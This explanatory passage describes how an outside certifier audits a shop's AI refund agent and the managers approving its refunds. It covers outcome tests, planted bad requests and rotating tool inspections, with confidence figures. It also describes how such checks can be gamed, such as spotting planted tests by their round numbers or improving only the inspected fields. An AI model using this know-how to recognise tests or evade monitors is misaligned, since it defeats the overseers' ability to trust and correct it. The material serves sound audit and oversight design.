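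**Outcome tests** detect fields that are filled in but useless. Software can easily check that a field isn't blank, but not that its contents are useful. So the certifier picks some refunds whose facts it already knows from the card processor or the customer. It gives an investigator only the shop's records and asks where the money went, who approved the refund and why. If she finds only "in line with policy" 1,500 times, she will have to answer that she can't tell. The method is similar to the household surveys of vaccination, since the facts come from outside the reporting system. The tests are slow, though, and 50 correct answers in a row rule out only failure rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence. A shop that learns the questions can also improve just the fields that answer them.

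**Unannounced checks** are the best remedy for managers approving requests without reading them. The certifier puts bad requests into the managers' queue, such as a £300 refund on a £60 order, and counts how many they refuse. Approving a planted request must not trigger a payment. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text on the tester's screen changed, so approving the altered text never ran anything dangerous. If managers refuse 14 out of 14 planted requests, the certifier can be 95% confident that their true refusal rate is at least 80%.

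The certifier should also count how many good refunds a manager turns down, because a manager who refuses everything would score 100% on the refusal rate. People may recognise planted requests, just as they may recognise the planted test actions that check the log. Managers who expect a few tests a month may read more carefully, but if they learn that the tests always involve round numbers, they will refuse the tests and approve real fraud.

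**Rotating samples** stop the shop from improving only what the certifier usually inspects. Each month the certifier might choose two of the agent's ten tools at random and examine their records much more closely than usual. A tool that the shop neglects then has a 51% chance of going three months without close inspection, and a 26% chance of going six. Changing the tools also makes the months harder to compare, because a worse result in July may only mean that July's tools were harder to log.

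The certifier should therefore keep its main random sample the same every month and add the rotating checks to it. If the shop does well on the fields and tools it knew the certifier would inspect, but badly on the ones chosen at random, it has probably been preparing for the inspection.
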